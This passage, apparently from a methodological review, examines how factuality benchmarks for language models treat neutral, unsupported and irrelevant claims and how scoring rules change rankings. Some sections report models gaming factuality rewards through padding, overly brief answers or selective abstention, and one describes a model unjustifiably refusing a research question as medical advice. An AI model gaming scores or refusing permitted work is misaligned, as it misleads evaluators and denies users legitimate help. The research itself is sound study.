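Annotators typically made these errors because the evidence was on another page. For example, Zamfir Arbore did work for the publication *Românul*, but this is mentioned in the article on *Românul* and not in his own. Annotators were instructed to search all of Wikipedia but sometimes didn't, probably because they worked at 15 seconds per fact. These mistakes make a system look less accurate than it is. The overall error rate can't be estimated from this sample, because it contains no facts labelled supported and therefore no errors in the system's favour.

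### Whole texts, sentences or atomic facts

Giving a whole text one label would be much faster than labelling 30 or 40 facts per response, but the annotator would have to combine many judgements into one. Studies of machine-written summaries usually assume that a single unsupported sentence makes the whole summary unfaithful to its source.

Zhang, Feng and Zhou (2026), in *Averaging Bias*, tested whether annotators follow that rule. If sᵢ is 1 for a faithful sentence and 0 for an unfaithful one, the strict label is the minimum of the sᵢ, while the label from an annotator who goes by general impression will be closer to their mean. For a summary with two faithful sentences and one unfaithful one, the minimum is 0 and the mean is 0.67. The benchmarks had only one human label per summary, so the researchers used five language models to judge the sentences and checked whether the minimum or the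 mean correlated better with the human labels.

The mean correlated better than the minimum for all five models on two of the four benchmarks, and for three of the five on the other two. None of the correlations was strong; they ranged from 0.07 to 0.47. Unreliable models could also produce this pattern even if the annotators were not at fault, because one false alarm lowers the minimum to 0 but barely changes the mean. The researchers calculated how many mistakes the models could make before this became a problem, and a manual check of 100 summaries found all five below that limit. The calculation assumes that mistakes on different sentences are independent, so the limit may be too high.

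Zhang and colleagues got more direct evidence by reading summaries that were labelled faithful but that all five models had objected to. They judged 61 of the 78 sentences flagged by all five models to be unfaithful, and the share ranged from 50% to 89% across benchmarks. They hid the models' verdicts during the review, but they labelled only flagged sentences, so a reviewer could guess the verdict. Leftover website text was common among the confirmed errors, especially in HaluEval, one of the two benchmarks with the clearest result. HaluEval also treats the reference summaries published with news articles as faithful without a person checking each one, so it is poor evidence about annotators. Annotators evidently pass some summaries that contain errors, but this study doesn't establish how large the problem is.

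Annotators also average over claims when they label single sentences rather than summaries. Zhang and colleagues repeated the analysis on two datasets of human-labelled sentences, using a model to split each sentence into four or five claims on average. The mean score of the claims correlated better with the human label in all ten comparisons. A FACTOR label should be less affected, since the annotator judges only one fact. But when that fact has two parts, as with Nauru and Tuvalu, an annotator could still round a half-right answer up to true.

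Min and colleagues also argue for splitting text into atomic facts because a strict rule gives a score of 0 both to a text with two-thirds of its facts supported and to one with a tenth supported. A "partly supported" label would separate these texts from fully correct ones, but annotators would have to agree on how much support is enough. Splitting avoids that question because annotators judge one fact at a time.

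But splitting can discard words that a claim needs. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *VERIFACT*, studied 451 facts that SAFE, an automatic fact-checking system, had extracted from model responses. Four annotators found that 12.68% were incomplete. About half of these (51%) had lost a condition, and another 38% left it unclear whom or what they referred to. For example, one response predicted that the price of gold would fall if demand for gold jewellery disappeared. The extracted fact said only that the price "could drop by 20-50% or more", without the condition, so an annotator would be checking a prediction that the model never made.

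Splitting also lost an average of 1.24 connections between events per response, which can hide errors. The Donne sentence, "Before completing his term, he became Chief Justice of Nauru and Tuvalu", reverses the order of events. But when it is split into "he completed his term" and "he became Chief Justice of Nauru and Tuvalu", both facts are correct.

To see whether this affected the results, Liu and colleagues had people restore the missing context and compared the labels before and after. The label changed for 24.9% of the repaired facts. Fewer were supported and more were contradicted, so incomplete facts had made the models look more accurate. A language model assigned these labels from web search results, and some of the changes may be noise in its judgements. The repaired facts also came from responses chosen because they had many such problems. If a quarter of the 12.68% changed label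 in ordinary text, about 3 facts in 100 would be affected. That is tolerable in an average over many responses, but it could matter when two models have similar scores, or for text full of conditions and causes, such as medical advice. Biographies are less prone to this problem because they tend to list dates and jobs.

Counting every atomic fact equally may also be a weakness, since a wrong answer to the user's question matters more than a wrong aside. Annotators in *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers* marked which claims answered the question directly, which allows a rough check. Among the claims that the evidence could settle, about 22% of both the direct answers and the supplementary claims were wrong. Equal weights would therefore have made little difference there, but they might matter for a model that gets the details right and the main point wrong.

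Atomic facts seem better units to label than whole sentences, provided that annotators still read the whole sentence. The Japanese benchmark restores details of time, cause and comparison that are lost when a sentence is split into claims, before anyone judges them. FActScore's rule about reading facts in context serves much the same purpose. Whole-sentence labels are easier to collect and keep conditions attached to the claims they limit. But each annotator must decide how much error a sentence can contain and still be labelled true, and the data don't record that decision.

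## What the neutral label covers

A neutral label means only that a continuation neither states nor contradicts the target fact. It applies whether the model changed the subject, offered an opinion or declined to answer. More than half of the continuations in the FACTOR study by Muhlgay and colleagues were neutral.

The same kinds of output occur in schemes that check every claim in a response, and some of these schemes have separate labels for them. The table uses constructed statements about Donne to compare FActScore, FactBench and JSFactCheckBench, the Japanese benchmark that *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers* introduced in October 2026. Under FACTOR's definitions, every example in the table would be neutral except the garbled text, because FACTOR's researchers discarded text of that kind.

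| Kind of output | Constructed example | FActScore | FactBench | JSFactCheckBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement on another subject | Auckland has two harbours. | Irrelevant | No special label | Normal factuality label, plus "Irrelevant" on a second scale |
| Claim the evidence does not settle | He kept a diary all his life. | Not supported | Undecidable | NotEnoughInfo |
| Opinion or recommendation | He deserved more recognition. | No special label | Opinions often undecidable, recommendations left out | Unevaluable |
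| Refusal or "I do not know" | I do not know what he did next. | Left out if it is the whole response | Left out | Unevaluable |
| Detail that depends on an earlier false statement | Oslo is the capital of Norway. (The model has just invented a novel that he set there.) | Irrelevant | No special label | No special label |
| Garbled text | He the of after which Nauru. | No special label | No special label | Unclear |

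These differences matter because some neutral output is much more useful than the rest, and a high neutral rate alone doesn't show whether a model is cautious or unhelpful. When Fatahi Bayat and colleagues asked four models to recommend restaurants in the Chinese city of Fuzhou, Gemini 1.5 Pro asked about cuisine and budget before naming any. The other three listed restaurants with invented or wrong details. But the researchers also judged a quarter of Gemini's refusals unjustified. In one, the model treated a question about studies of the interval between COVID vaccine doses as a request for medical advice.

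### The labels in JSFactCheckBench

Annotators gave each of the 1,913 claims one label for factuality and another for its importance to the user's question. These are the counts:

| | Supported | Refuted | NotEnoughInfo | Unevaluable | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main | 250 | 70 | 140 | 23 | 483 |
| Sub | 625 | 172 | 345 | 108 | 1,250 |
| Irrelevant | 54 | 8 | 74 | 44 | 180 |
| All claims | 929 (48.6%) | 250 (13.1%) | 559 (29.2%) | 175 (9.1%) | 1,913 |

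NotEnoughInfo is for factual claims that the available pages neither confirm nor refute. One example from the guidelines is the claim that the baseball player Ohtani was born at 21:03 on July 5, 1994. Many pages could confirm the date, but few would give the time of birth. Another is the claim that, according to sources close to the matter, there was a non-public agreement.

Annotators had an average of 9.42 pages to read per claim, and only two claims had no acceptable page. But the NotEnoughInfo label still depends on how the researchers limited the evidence. They allowed at most ten pages per claim, all from approved domains, and excluded PDF files because long documents would have taken too much time. Annotators also could not use pages behind a login or paywall, or follow links to other pages. A fact that appears only in a long government report could therefore be labelled NotEnoughInfo.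 The 29.2% also leaves out claims that one annotator labelled NotEnoughInfo and another labelled "supported" or "refuted", because those two labels took precedence.

A claim is Unevaluable if it looks like an assertion but nobody could verify it even in principle. The guidelines list four subtypes:

- **Relative evaluation only.** The claim uses a word such as "large" or "sufficient" without a standard of comparison. An example is that the Japanese government allocates a large budget to scholarships for international students. If the claim gives a figure, such as 22.2 billion yen, annotators check it in the normal way.
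- **Hypothetical conditional.** The claim describes what would follow from an event without asserting that the event happened, such as a prediction that the facts will emerge if an alleged incident was real.
- **Metalinguistic statement.** The model describes its own position or limits, for example by writing that it cannot provide details about specific individuals.
- **Value or normative statement.** The claim concerns what is desirable or what somebody should do, such as that the government should be more transparent.

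The neutral label covers refusals as well as opinions and predictions, so the 9.1% doesn't measure how often the models declined to answer. Measuring refusals would require counting metalinguistic statements separately.

The label "unclear" is for text that an annotator can't read as a statement. Before using it, annotators had to try to fill in a missing subject from the question and the rest of the response. They still marked 20 of 1,952 claims as unclear, and the researchers removed these along with 19 duplicates. Some of the unclear claims may have been readable in the original response, because the software can make text unclear when it splits a response into claims.

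### Importance to the question

The importance scale rates what a claim contributes to the answer, regardless of whether it is true. A claim is Main if it would stand on its own as a full or partial answer, Sub if it gives related information without answering the question, and Irrelevant if it is unrelated to the question. In the guidelines' example, "What is the capital of Japan?", "It is Tokyo" is Main, "It became the capital in 1869" is Sub, and a remark about Osaka's food culture is Irrelevant.

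"I do not know" is also Main, because it responds directly to the question. On the factuality scale it would be Unevaluable, because it is a statement about the model itself. A single neutral label would not distinguish it from a digression about Osaka.

Annotators labelled about two-thirds of the irrelevant claims (118 of 180) NotEnoughInfo or Unevaluable, compared with about a third of the main claims (163 of 483). So irrelevant claims are harder to check, but the neutral label also covers direct answers that annotators could not establish as right or wrong.

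In FActScore, by contrast, annotators who mark a fact "irrelevant" do not judge whether it is true. Min and colleagues use the label both for facts that depend on a previous mistake and for facts that have nothing to do with the biography's subject. For example, a sentence in one biography of John Estes described William Estes, an actor in the police drama *Blue Bloods*, and annotators marked all four of its facts as irrelevant.

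The overall share of irrelevant facts combines digressions like this with the consequences of earlier mistakes. It was similar for the two systems, at 14.0% for InstructGPT and 14.8% for PerplexityAI. But 24.7% of PerplexityAI's biographies contained sentences that were irrelevant in themselves, compared with 0.5% of InstructGPT's. PerplexityAI often copied search results that had little to do with the person, while InstructGPT had no search, and its irrelevant facts mostly followed from its own mistakes. Improving PerplexityAI would therefore require fixing its search.

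Keeping relevance on a separate scale, as in JSFactCheckBench, preserves more information. Of its 180 irrelevant claims, annotators found 54 supported and 8 refuted. Neither scheme is complete, though. In JSFactCheckBench, annotators cannot mark a true detail that depends on a false one.

### When the source is silent

When a source neither confirms nor contradicts a claim, JSFactCheckBench labels the claim NotEnoughInfo. FActScore labels it not supported, the same label it gives to a claim that Wikipedia contradicts.

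FActScore's rule is easiest to defend when the source would very probably have mentioned the fact. The film missing from an actress's Wikipedia page, described earlier, is such a case, since Wikipedia usually records notable film roles and the film's own page didn't mention her either. Min and colleagues put this example in the same category as PerplexityAI's claim that the actor Kang Ji-hwan had donated money to various charities, which his page doesn't mention. That omission is much weaker evidence against the claim, because plenty of people give to charity without anyone adding it to Wikipedia.

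A short calculation shows how much this can matter. Let p be the probability that a claim is true before anyone looks it up, and c the probability that the source would mention it if it were true. If the source never confirms a false claim, the probability that the claim is true despite the source's silence is

p(1 − c) / (1 − pc).

Suppose a claim has a 50% probability of being true before anyone checks the source (p = 50%), and the source doesn't mention it. If the source would include 90% of true claims of this type, the probability falls to about 9%, and "not supported" is nearly equivalent to "false". If the source would include only 20% of them, the probability is still 44%, and treating the claim as false would be wrong almost half the time.

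If the pages don't mention an event, however, that supports a claim that it did not happen. The JSFactCheckBench guidelines include the example of a claim that Japan's weather agency had made no announcement of extreme heat starting in April 2024. No page is likely to state this outright, so annotators label such a claim supported if none of the pages mentions an announcement, and add a comment that they found no trace of one.

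This is a practical rule, but it treats a claim and its denial unequally. If the pages don't mention the announcement, a model's statement that the agency made it is labelled NotEnoughInfo, while a statement that the agency didn't make it is labelled supported. Under a more consistent rule, annotators would judge in both cases whether the pages would have mentioned the announcement if it had been made. If so, the denial is supported and the assertion refuted, and if not, both are unsettled. But annotators would have to estimate how complete the pages are, and they might disagree.

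Evidence can also discredit a claim without addressing it. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (2026) describes cases in which the evidence shows that a claim came from a satirical or fabricated news site. The reference label is "refuted", but the judge model's answer was that the passages didn't mention the event itself. Both answers are defensible, and the paper treats the choice as a question of label policy. "Refuted" seems the more useful label because most readers would want the claim rejected, but annotators can't be expected to choose it unless the guidelines tell them to.

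Qiu, Han and Huang (2026), in *Evidence Absence Is Not Evidence Insufficiency*, point out that a "not enough information" label applies to a claim paired with particular evidence, since one set of pages can leave a claim unsettled while another refutes it. For claims about scientific findings, they also compared empty evidence and unrelated passages with passages that discuss the right topic but leave the claim open, and found that the type of insufficient evidence matters.

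The last type, related but incomplete evidence, is hard to construct. Two annotators examined 250 candidates and judged that 89.2% had insufficient evidence, while the rest supported or refuted the claim, or were ambiguous or unusable. This type is also hard for models to recognise. A model trained only on empty evidence identified other empty cases perfectly but recognised none of 54 human-checked cases with related but incomplete evidence. When trained on unrelated passages instead, it recognised about 22% of those cases and wrongly labelled 57% as supported. Qiu and colleagues tested models, so their results don't establish that people make the same mistake. It would still be sensible to include related but incomplete evidence in annotators' practice examples, since off-topic pages are easy to dismiss.

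### FactBench's undecidable label

The 2025 version of FactBench, by Fatahi Bayat and colleagues, labels a claim "undecidable" when web search results neither support nor contradict it. A language model, Llama 3 70B, assigns the label after up to five rounds of searching. It first sorts the parts of the response by type and discards questions, instructions and statements about the responding model, so refusals and most recommendations never receive a factuality label.

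The researchers give three reasons why a claim may be undecidable: it may be accurate but lack context, web results may not cover it, or it may combine facts in a plausible way that nobody can verify. One example is the claim that LLaMA, Meta's family of language models, supports multiple input formats. Whether this is true depends on the version, which the claim doesn't specify.

Opinions can also make a checkable claim undecidable. Two Llama models generated recommendations for the same guidebook to the Debian operating system. The smaller model's text described it as a guidebook of Debian basics, which the search results supported. The larger model's text called it "a solid foundation" for understanding those basics, and the label was undecidable because one source praised the book but noted that it lacked depth. An annotator could instead judge whether the book covers Debian basics separately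 from the praise. This would credit the accurate part of the larger model's text but add a step for every adjective.

Two people checked 570 claims that had been labelled undecidable, taken from 100 responses, and found 57% of them factual. The share ranged from 51% for the largest Llama model to 68% for GPT-4o. Most of these claims were therefore decidable, and the label often reflected the limits of the automatic search rather than the claim itself. The remaining 43% may include some that the human checkers could not settle either.

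This result is very different from the check of FActScore described earlier, in which only 3 of 30 unsupported facts turned out to be true. The two samples aren't comparable enough to show that one scheme is better. FActScore's sample came from ChatGPT's biographies of obscure people and included facts that Wikipedia contradicted, while FactBench puts contradicted claims under a separate label. But no single assumption about unsettled claims will work everywhere, because treating them as false would have been right for most of the unsupported biographical facts and wrong for most of FactBench's undecidable claims.

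In the main human study, annotators labelled 4,467 claims as either "factual" or "other". "Other" covered both refuted claims and those the annotators could not settle. These labels can test whether FactBench recognises supported claims, but not whether it correctly distinguishes unsupported claims from undecidable ones.

### What neutral means in natural language inference

FACTOR's three labels come from natural language inference, where the meaning of neutral is disputed. *No Strong Feelings One Way or Another* (Nighojkar, Laverghetta and Licato, 2023) criticises instructions that define it only as "neither" or as something that "might be correct". The paper distinguishes true neutrals, where the annotator finds no strong reason to choose either entailment or contradiction, from conflicting neutrals, where there are strong reasons for both.

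One of their examples concerns which way two people in an embrace are facing. They face opposite ways in an ordinary hug, but the same way if one is holding the other from behind. The clearest conflicting case among continuations is one that contradicts itself about the target fact. It contains more about the fact than a continuation on another subject does, so labelling both "neutral" loses information.

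The distinction is convincing, but the evidence for it is indirect. Nighojkar and colleagues had no record of why annotators chose neutral, so they inferred the two types from how the votes split, but a split vote could also come from carelessness. They also trained five small models on several sets of four labels. A catch-all "disagreement" label gave the worst results. Splitting any of the three standard labels by level of agreement worked better, so the improvement wasn't specific to neutral.

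Nighojkar and colleagues also examined UNLI, a dataset in which annotators rated how likely a hypothesis was by moving a slider from "impossible" to "very likely". One pair described a singer performing on stage, with the hypothesis that a singer is on *American Idol*. Another described a boy in a paddling pool, with the hypothesis that he is cooling off during the summer. Four of five annotators had called each pair neutral in the original three-label data, but the first scored 0.01 on the slider and the second 0.89. They conclude that people didn't know where neutral belonged on the scale.

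Another explanation is that the annotators understood the slider well enough, since a boy in a paddling pool probably is cooling off in summer and few singers are on *American Idol*. Annotators of continuations also need to distinguish how likely a statement is from whether the text shows it to be true or false. If a model writes that Donne "stayed in the law", the target fact becomes more likely, but the label should still be neutral.

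As the two sunken boats showed, a label can also depend on whether two texts describe the same thing. *On Reference (In-)Determinacy in Natural Language Inference* (Chen, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) added a fourth label, "ambiguous", for pairs where this is unclear and affects the answer. Suppose a claim puts Sabbir Khan's debut as a film director in 2001, and a passage states that "he" made his debut in 2009. If "he" is Khan, the passage contradicts the claim. But a passage about deposits of rare-earth elements is neutral towards a claim about coal in Wales wherever the deposits are, because coal isn't a rare-earth element. Of 1,143 pairs, the researchers labelled 905 neutral and 135 ambiguous. These proportions aren't typical, because the researchers chose pairs in which a model had labelled a passage as supporting or contradicting the claim even though it probably came from the wrong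 Wikipedia page.

Even when annotators interpret a text the same way, they may label it differently. *Agree, Disagree, Explain* (Hong, Chen and colleagues, 2025) sorts annotators' written explanations by type of reasoning. In one example, two annotators both reasoned that the premise didn't mention something, but one chose neutral and the other contradiction. They disagreed about what an omission means, and FActScore and JSFactCheckBench also differ in how they treat omissions. In one of the paper's datasets, four people labelled the same items, and the share each called neutral ranged from 44% to nearly 60%. A difference of that size between two language models could therefore come entirely from who labelled their text.

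### Writing the guidelines

A guideline should at least define neutral directly, instead of as whatever remains after true and false. *In the Eye of the Beholder* (2026) tells annotators that a premise is neutral if it doesn't provide enough information to determine whether the hypothesis is definitely true or false. *Not another Negation Benchmark* (2022) gives a practical test for entailment: it should be impossible to assert the premise while denying the hypothesis.

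For Donne, the test gives "He became Chief Justice of Nauru, but he did not become Chief Justice of Nauru and Tuvalu." This makes sense, so the continuation doesn't entail the target fact. A similar test for contradiction gives "He became Chief Justice of Nauru, and he became Chief Justice of Nauru and Tuvalu." This is repetitive but consistent, so the continuation doesn't contradict the fact either. A continuation that passes both tests is neutral under the strict rule.

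These definitions assume that the text makes a statement, so they don't cover refusals, opinions or garbled output. For continuations, annotators could follow every neutral label with a short series of questions:

1. Can you read the text as a statement? If not, mark it unclear.
2. Does it assert something about the world? If not, record whether it is a refusal or an opinion.
3. Is it clear whom and what it refers to? If the label depends on the answer, mark it ambiguous.
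4. Does it give strong reasons for both true and false? If so, mark it conflicting.
5. Does it touch on the target fact at all? Separate partial or vague statements of the fact from text on another subject.

Claim-checking also needs a rule for sources that don't address a claim. The rule should specify when the omission counts against the claim, and whether the same standard applies to claims that something did not happen.

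Annotators could also give a reason in their own words. *In the Eye of the Beholder* collects a one-sentence explanation and a confidence score from 1 to 6 with every label. Requiring explanations only for neutral items would take less work, and researchers could use them to divide those items later if the original categories turned out to be wrong.

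## How the treatment of neutral output changes the score

Suppose annotators have labelled a set of continuations and found T true, F false and N neutral. To turn these counts into a single score, researchers have to decide what a neutral label is worth. They have three simple options:

- Leave neutral items out: T / (T + F). This is factual accuracy, the measure used in the FACTOR study.
- Count neutral items as not true: T / (T + F + N).
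- Count neutral items as acceptable: (T + N) / (T + F + N).

They can also avoid the choice by reporting factual accuracy together with the neutral rate, N / (T + F + N).

The table applies the three options to invented models with 100 continuations each.

| | Cautious model | Moderate model | Talkative model |
|---|---|---|---|
| True, false, neutral | 18, 2, 80 | 50, 20, 30 | 60, 40, 0 |
| Neutral left out | 90% | 71% | 60% |
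| Neutral counted as not true | 18% | 50% | 60% |
| Neutral counted as acceptable | 98% | 80% | 60% |

The cautious model ranks first or last depending on how neutral items are treated. In this example, the models rank in the same order whether neutral items are left out or counted as acceptable, but the two rules can produce different rankings. A model with one true continuation, one false and 98 neutral would have a factual accuracy of 50% with neutral items left out, but would score 99% if they were accepted.

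All three scores can be calculated from factual accuracy, a, and the neutral rate, n. Counting neutral items as not true gives a(1 − n), and counting them as acceptable gives 1 − (1 − a)(1 − n). A single score doesn't determine both a and n. For example, a score of 45% with neutral items counted as not true could come from a model that is neutral half the time and right in 90% of the remaining items, or from one that is never neutral and right 45% of the time. This is the best argument for reporting accuracy and the neutral rate together. However, two numbers don't always produce a ranking, since one model may be more accurate and the other less often neutral.

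In claim-checking, a neutral label often means that a claim is either true or false but the evidence didn't settle which. The share of true claims must then lie between the score that counts neutral items as not true and the score that counts them as acceptable. *AgenticFinBench* (2026), a test of AI agents on financial tasks, applies this reasoning by reporting unverified claims separately from hallucinated ones and treating the sum of the two as an upper bound on the hallucination rate. Such a bound can be far above the true rate, since 57% of FactBench's undecidable claims turned out to be factual when people rechecked them.

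### FActScore under two rules

Min and colleagues published the share of each label in FActScore, so readers can recalculate the scores. The published score excludes biographies that a system declined to write, but counts irrelevant facts against the system by keeping them in the denominator.

| System | Supported | Not supported | Irrelevant | Declined to answer | Score with irrelevant facts counted | Score without irrelevant facts |
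|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | 42.3% | 43.2% | 14.0% | 0.5% | 42.5% | 49.5% |
| ChatGPT | 50.0% | 27.5% | 8.3% | 14.2% | 58.3% | 64.5% |
| PerplexityAI | 64.9% | 11.1% | 14.8% | 9.3% | 71.5% | 85.4% |

The figures in the last column are calculated here from the 2023 label shares; Min and colleagues did not report them. The PerplexityAI figure, for example, is 64.9 / (64.9 + 11.1). Calculating the figures biography by biography could give slightly different results.

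The order of the systems stays the same, but PerplexityAI's lead over ChatGPT grows from 13 points to 21. PerplexityAI gains the most because it had more irrelevant facts than unsupported ones. Which score is fairer depends on why the facts were irrelevant. InstructGPT's irrelevant facts mostly followed from its own mistakes, so leaving them out avoids penalising one mistake several times. PerplexityAI often copied unrelated search results. Its 85.4% is a reasonable estimate of how often its relevant statements were right, but doesn't reflect the irrelevant text that someone asking for a biography would also have had to read.

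The scores also ignore refusals, where a model declined to write a biography. If refusals counted as unsupported, the scores would be the shares in the table's "Supported" column, and ChatGPT's lead over InstructGPT would shrink from 16 points to 8.

### What each rule rewards

Consider a model that can either state a fact, with probability p of being right, or write something neutral.

If neutral items count as not true, stating a fact that has probability p of being right earns p on average, and a neutral continuation earns nothing. Guessing therefore raises the expected score, however small p is. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) prove this in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* for any test that marks answers only as right or wrong, and argue that such tests help to keep models guessing. Of the ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and one gave partial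 credit.

Counting neutral continuations as acceptable reverses the incentive. Each one earns full credit, so a model could get a perfect score by never making a factual claim.

If neutral items are excluded, stating a fact raises the expected score only when p, the probability that the fact is true, is higher than the model's current accuracy. Avoiding a doubtful fact raises that accuracy, so the next fact needs a higher p to raise the score. The best strategy is therefore to state only the fact with the highest p.

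GPT-J and OPT-66B, the models in the FACTOR study, had been trained to predict text, not to do well on this score. Their neutral continuations were probably ordinary changes of subject rather than a way of avoiding difficult facts. The incentives become a problem when developers train models on a score or use it to choose between models.

*Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (Amatya, Setty and colleagues, 2026) shows how much a score can depend on the treatment of responses that contain no claims. The researchers applied five methods of training for factuality to the same small Llama model. One of these, FAITH, taught the model to give one-word answers. On general instructions that called for facts, its responses contained an average of 0.1 checkable claims, compared with 29.4 for the original model. FAITH scored 0.101 when responses without claims were given zero precision, and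 0.781 when they were left out. The original model scored 0.618, so FAITH could appear either much worse or better than the original, depending on the scoring rule.

Another method, FLAME, raised accuracy on attempted questions from 18.1% to 21.5% in a test of 1,000 SimpleQA questions. But the model also declined more questions, 85.1% instead of 81.2%, and the number it got right fell from 34 to 32. The higher accuracy came from slightly more selective answering rather than greater knowledge.

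Rewarding accuracy during training has led to similar behaviour. *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes models that learned to minimise errors by giving overly brief or uninformative answers. In *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025), by contrast, training on precision alone raised precision by 24.7 points and also increased the number of supported facts. But the new answers won only 43.5% of comparisons with the original model's, apparently because some facts were less relevant. An extra reward for detail lowered the win rate to 36.9%, as the model added true but general statements that had little to do with the question. Rewarding precision and relevance together gave a win rate of 54.4% and kept most of the gain in precision.

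Neutral text can also be counted as true, as such padding shows. A checker that tests only whether evidence supports a claim gives full credit for an irrelevant truth. When Amatya and colleagues stopped crediting irrelevant claims, precision fell for every method that produced long answers, by 4 to 7 points on biographies and 11 to 15 points on general instructions. These drops are probably overestimates, because a language model judged which claims were irrelevant, and people agreed with only 55% of its decisions to remove a claim.

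### Non-answers and off-topic text

The rule that neutral output is acceptable has a precedent in *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021), which contains 817 questions that people often answer wrongly because of a common misconception. *TruthfulQA* counts an answer as truthful if it avoids asserting anything false. A true statement on another subject is therefore truthful, and a model that answered every question with "No comment" would get a perfect score for truthfulness.

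Lin and colleagues knew that truthfulness alone would be a poor standard, so they also judged whether each answer was informative, that is, whether it reduced the uncertainty raised by the question. *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (2022) gave its raters instructions for applying both labels. "I am not sure" is truthful but not informative. If the question is what happens when you smash a mirror, "7 years of bad luck" is informative but not truthful.

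The second label, informativeness, changes the results considerably. With the standard prompt, the largest GPT-3 model gave truthful answers to 20.4% of the questions. A prompt that encouraged truthfulness raised this to 58.1%, but the share of answers that were both truthful and informative rose only from 18.2% to 21.4%. Most of the gain came from replacing false answers with non-answers. This has some value for users who might have believed the false answers, but it is not evidence that the prompt brought out much more knowledge. UnifiedQA, a model with only 60 million parameters, was truthful almost as often as GPT-3 with this prompt, at 58.0%, but only 8.0% of its answers were both truthful and informative. The scoring problem remains, although these models are long out of date.

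*SelfCheckGPT* (Manakul, Liusie and Gales, 2023) took almost the opposite approach to off-topic text. Annotators labelled 1,908 sentences from encyclopedia-style passages written by GPT-3. An accurate sentence scored 0, a related sentence with some false information scored 0.5, and a "major inaccurate" sentence scored 1. The last label was for entirely hallucinated sentences, which the researchers explained as unrelated to the topic. Annotators gave it to 39.9% of the sentences.

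SelfCheckGPT's practice of counting off-topic sentences as major inaccuracies is defensible for GPT-3, which had no search engine and would usually have invented whatever it wrote about the wrong subject. It works less well for a system that copies real but irrelevant search results. For example, a biography of John Estes described the actor William Estes instead. Its sentence about *Blue Bloods* would be a major inaccuracy under SelfCheckGPT's definition but truthful under TruthfulQA's. FActScore's annotators labelled the biography's facts irrelevant, which lowered the score, while a scheme that leaves out neutral items would ignore them.

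One of the automatic scorers in *SelfCheckGPT* leaves neutral out. It uses a natural language inference model to compare a sentence with other passages that GPT-3 wrote about the same subject. If that model gives probability e to entailment and c to contradiction, the score is c / (c + e), so the probability of neutral has no effect. Suppose the model assigns a sentence and passage probabilities of 98% for neutral, 1.5% for contradiction and 0.5% for entailment. The score is 0.75, the same as if the probabilities were 75% for contradiction, 25% for entailment and zero for neutral. Human labels have a similar weakness, because when nearly everything is neutral, factual accuracy depends on so few items that a handful of labels can change it a lot.

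### A target number of facts

For long responses, one way to discourage silence is to set a target for how much the response should contain. Wei, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Long-Form Factuality in Large Language Models*, introduced F1@K for this purpose. K is the number of supported facts that a user would want. If a response has S supported and F unsupported facts, then

precision = S / (S + F), recall = min(S / K, 1),

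and F1@K is their harmonic mean, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). It is 0 if the response has no supported facts. As long as S is no greater than K, the formula simplifies to 2S / (S + F + K).

Take three invented responses:

| | Short: 5 supported, 0 unsupported | Medium: 15 supported, 5 unsupported | Long: 20 supported, 20 unsupported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | 100% | 75% | 50% |
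| F1@5 | 100% | 86% | 67% |
| F1@20 | 40% | 75% | 67% |
| F1@60 | 15% | 38% | 40% |

With a target of K = 20, the short response no longer scores highest, although everything in it is right. Each response scores highest for some value of K. At K = 60, the long response scores highest even though half of it is unsupported.

The choice of K therefore needs a reason, such as the length of answer that users want. Amatya and colleagues set K at the median number of claims in responses from a group of models. They found that changing the group could shift F1@K by more than 0.1 for identical responses, more than most of the differences between the methods they compared.

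A target number of facts can also encourage padding. Wei, Yang and colleagues' automatic checker should limit this, because it tests each fact for relevance before checking whether evidence supports it. F1@K would be of little use in the FACTOR study, because there is no preferred length when only a single fact is targeted.

### Penalties for wrong answers

Recent benchmarks more often address the problem by subtracting points for mistakes. If each false answer costs k points and a neutral one costs nothing, the score is

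(T − kF) / (T + F + N).

If a true answer scores 1, a neutral one 0 and a false one −k, an answer with probability p of being true scores p − k(1 − p) on average. Answering therefore scores at least as well as staying neutral only if p is at least k / (k + 1). With k = 0, neutral answers count the same as false ones. Raising k gradually moves the ranking of models toward one based only on the number of false answers, which is also the ranking when neutral answers count as acceptable.

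*Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026) uses a penalty of 4, so a system should answer only if it is at least 80% confident. Kalai and colleagues instead choose a confidence threshold t and set the penalty at t / (1 − t), which is 1 for 50% and 9 for 90%. They also want the test instructions to state the threshold, because a model otherwise has no information about how cautious to be. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* deliberately omits the threshold from its instructions because it measures how systems behave as sold. Both designs make sense for questions, but a model that is just continuing a Wikipedia passage has no instructions to follow.

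*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) sets the penalty for a wrong answer at 1, and its score runs from −100 to 100. Only three of 36 models scored above zero at launch, so a model that refused every question would have scored zero and come fourth. Jackson and colleagues suggest that a penalty of 0.5 might be better. Scores have risen a lot since launch, and a model that refused every question would no longer rank near the top.

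The scoring rule still determines which model ranks first. On Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the autumn 2026 version, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon has the best net score, at 54. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, at 68% of all questions, and a net score of 46. The published figures imply that Claude Fable 5.1 got about 22% wrong, while Gemini 4 Carbon got about 59% right and 5% wrong. Excluding partial answers and refusals, Gemini 4 Carbon was right about 93% of the time and Claude Fable 5.1 about 76%. With the penalty of 0.5 that Jackson and colleagues considered, the two would be almost tied.

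Another Google model, Gemini 4 Argon, has the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%. Artificial Analysis defines this rate as the share of wrong answers among all responses that were not correct. *Jais 3* (2026) uses a related measure, the share of non-correct responses in which the model abstains. Neither measure gives the chance that a given answer is wrong. A model that gets 98 out of 100 questions right and guesses wrongly on the other two has a hallucination rate of 100%.

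SimpleQA's F-score is a milder compromise. *Towards Lightweight Reliability* (2026) writes a similar score as the harmonic mean of accuracy on all questions and accuracy on attempted ones, which simplifies to

2T / (2T + 2F + N).

An abstention adds half as much to the denominator as a wrong answer, so guessing raises the expected score whenever the chance of being right is more than half the current F-score. A model with an F-score of 60% would gain from any guess with more than a 30% chance of being right, so this measure still encourages a good deal of guessing.

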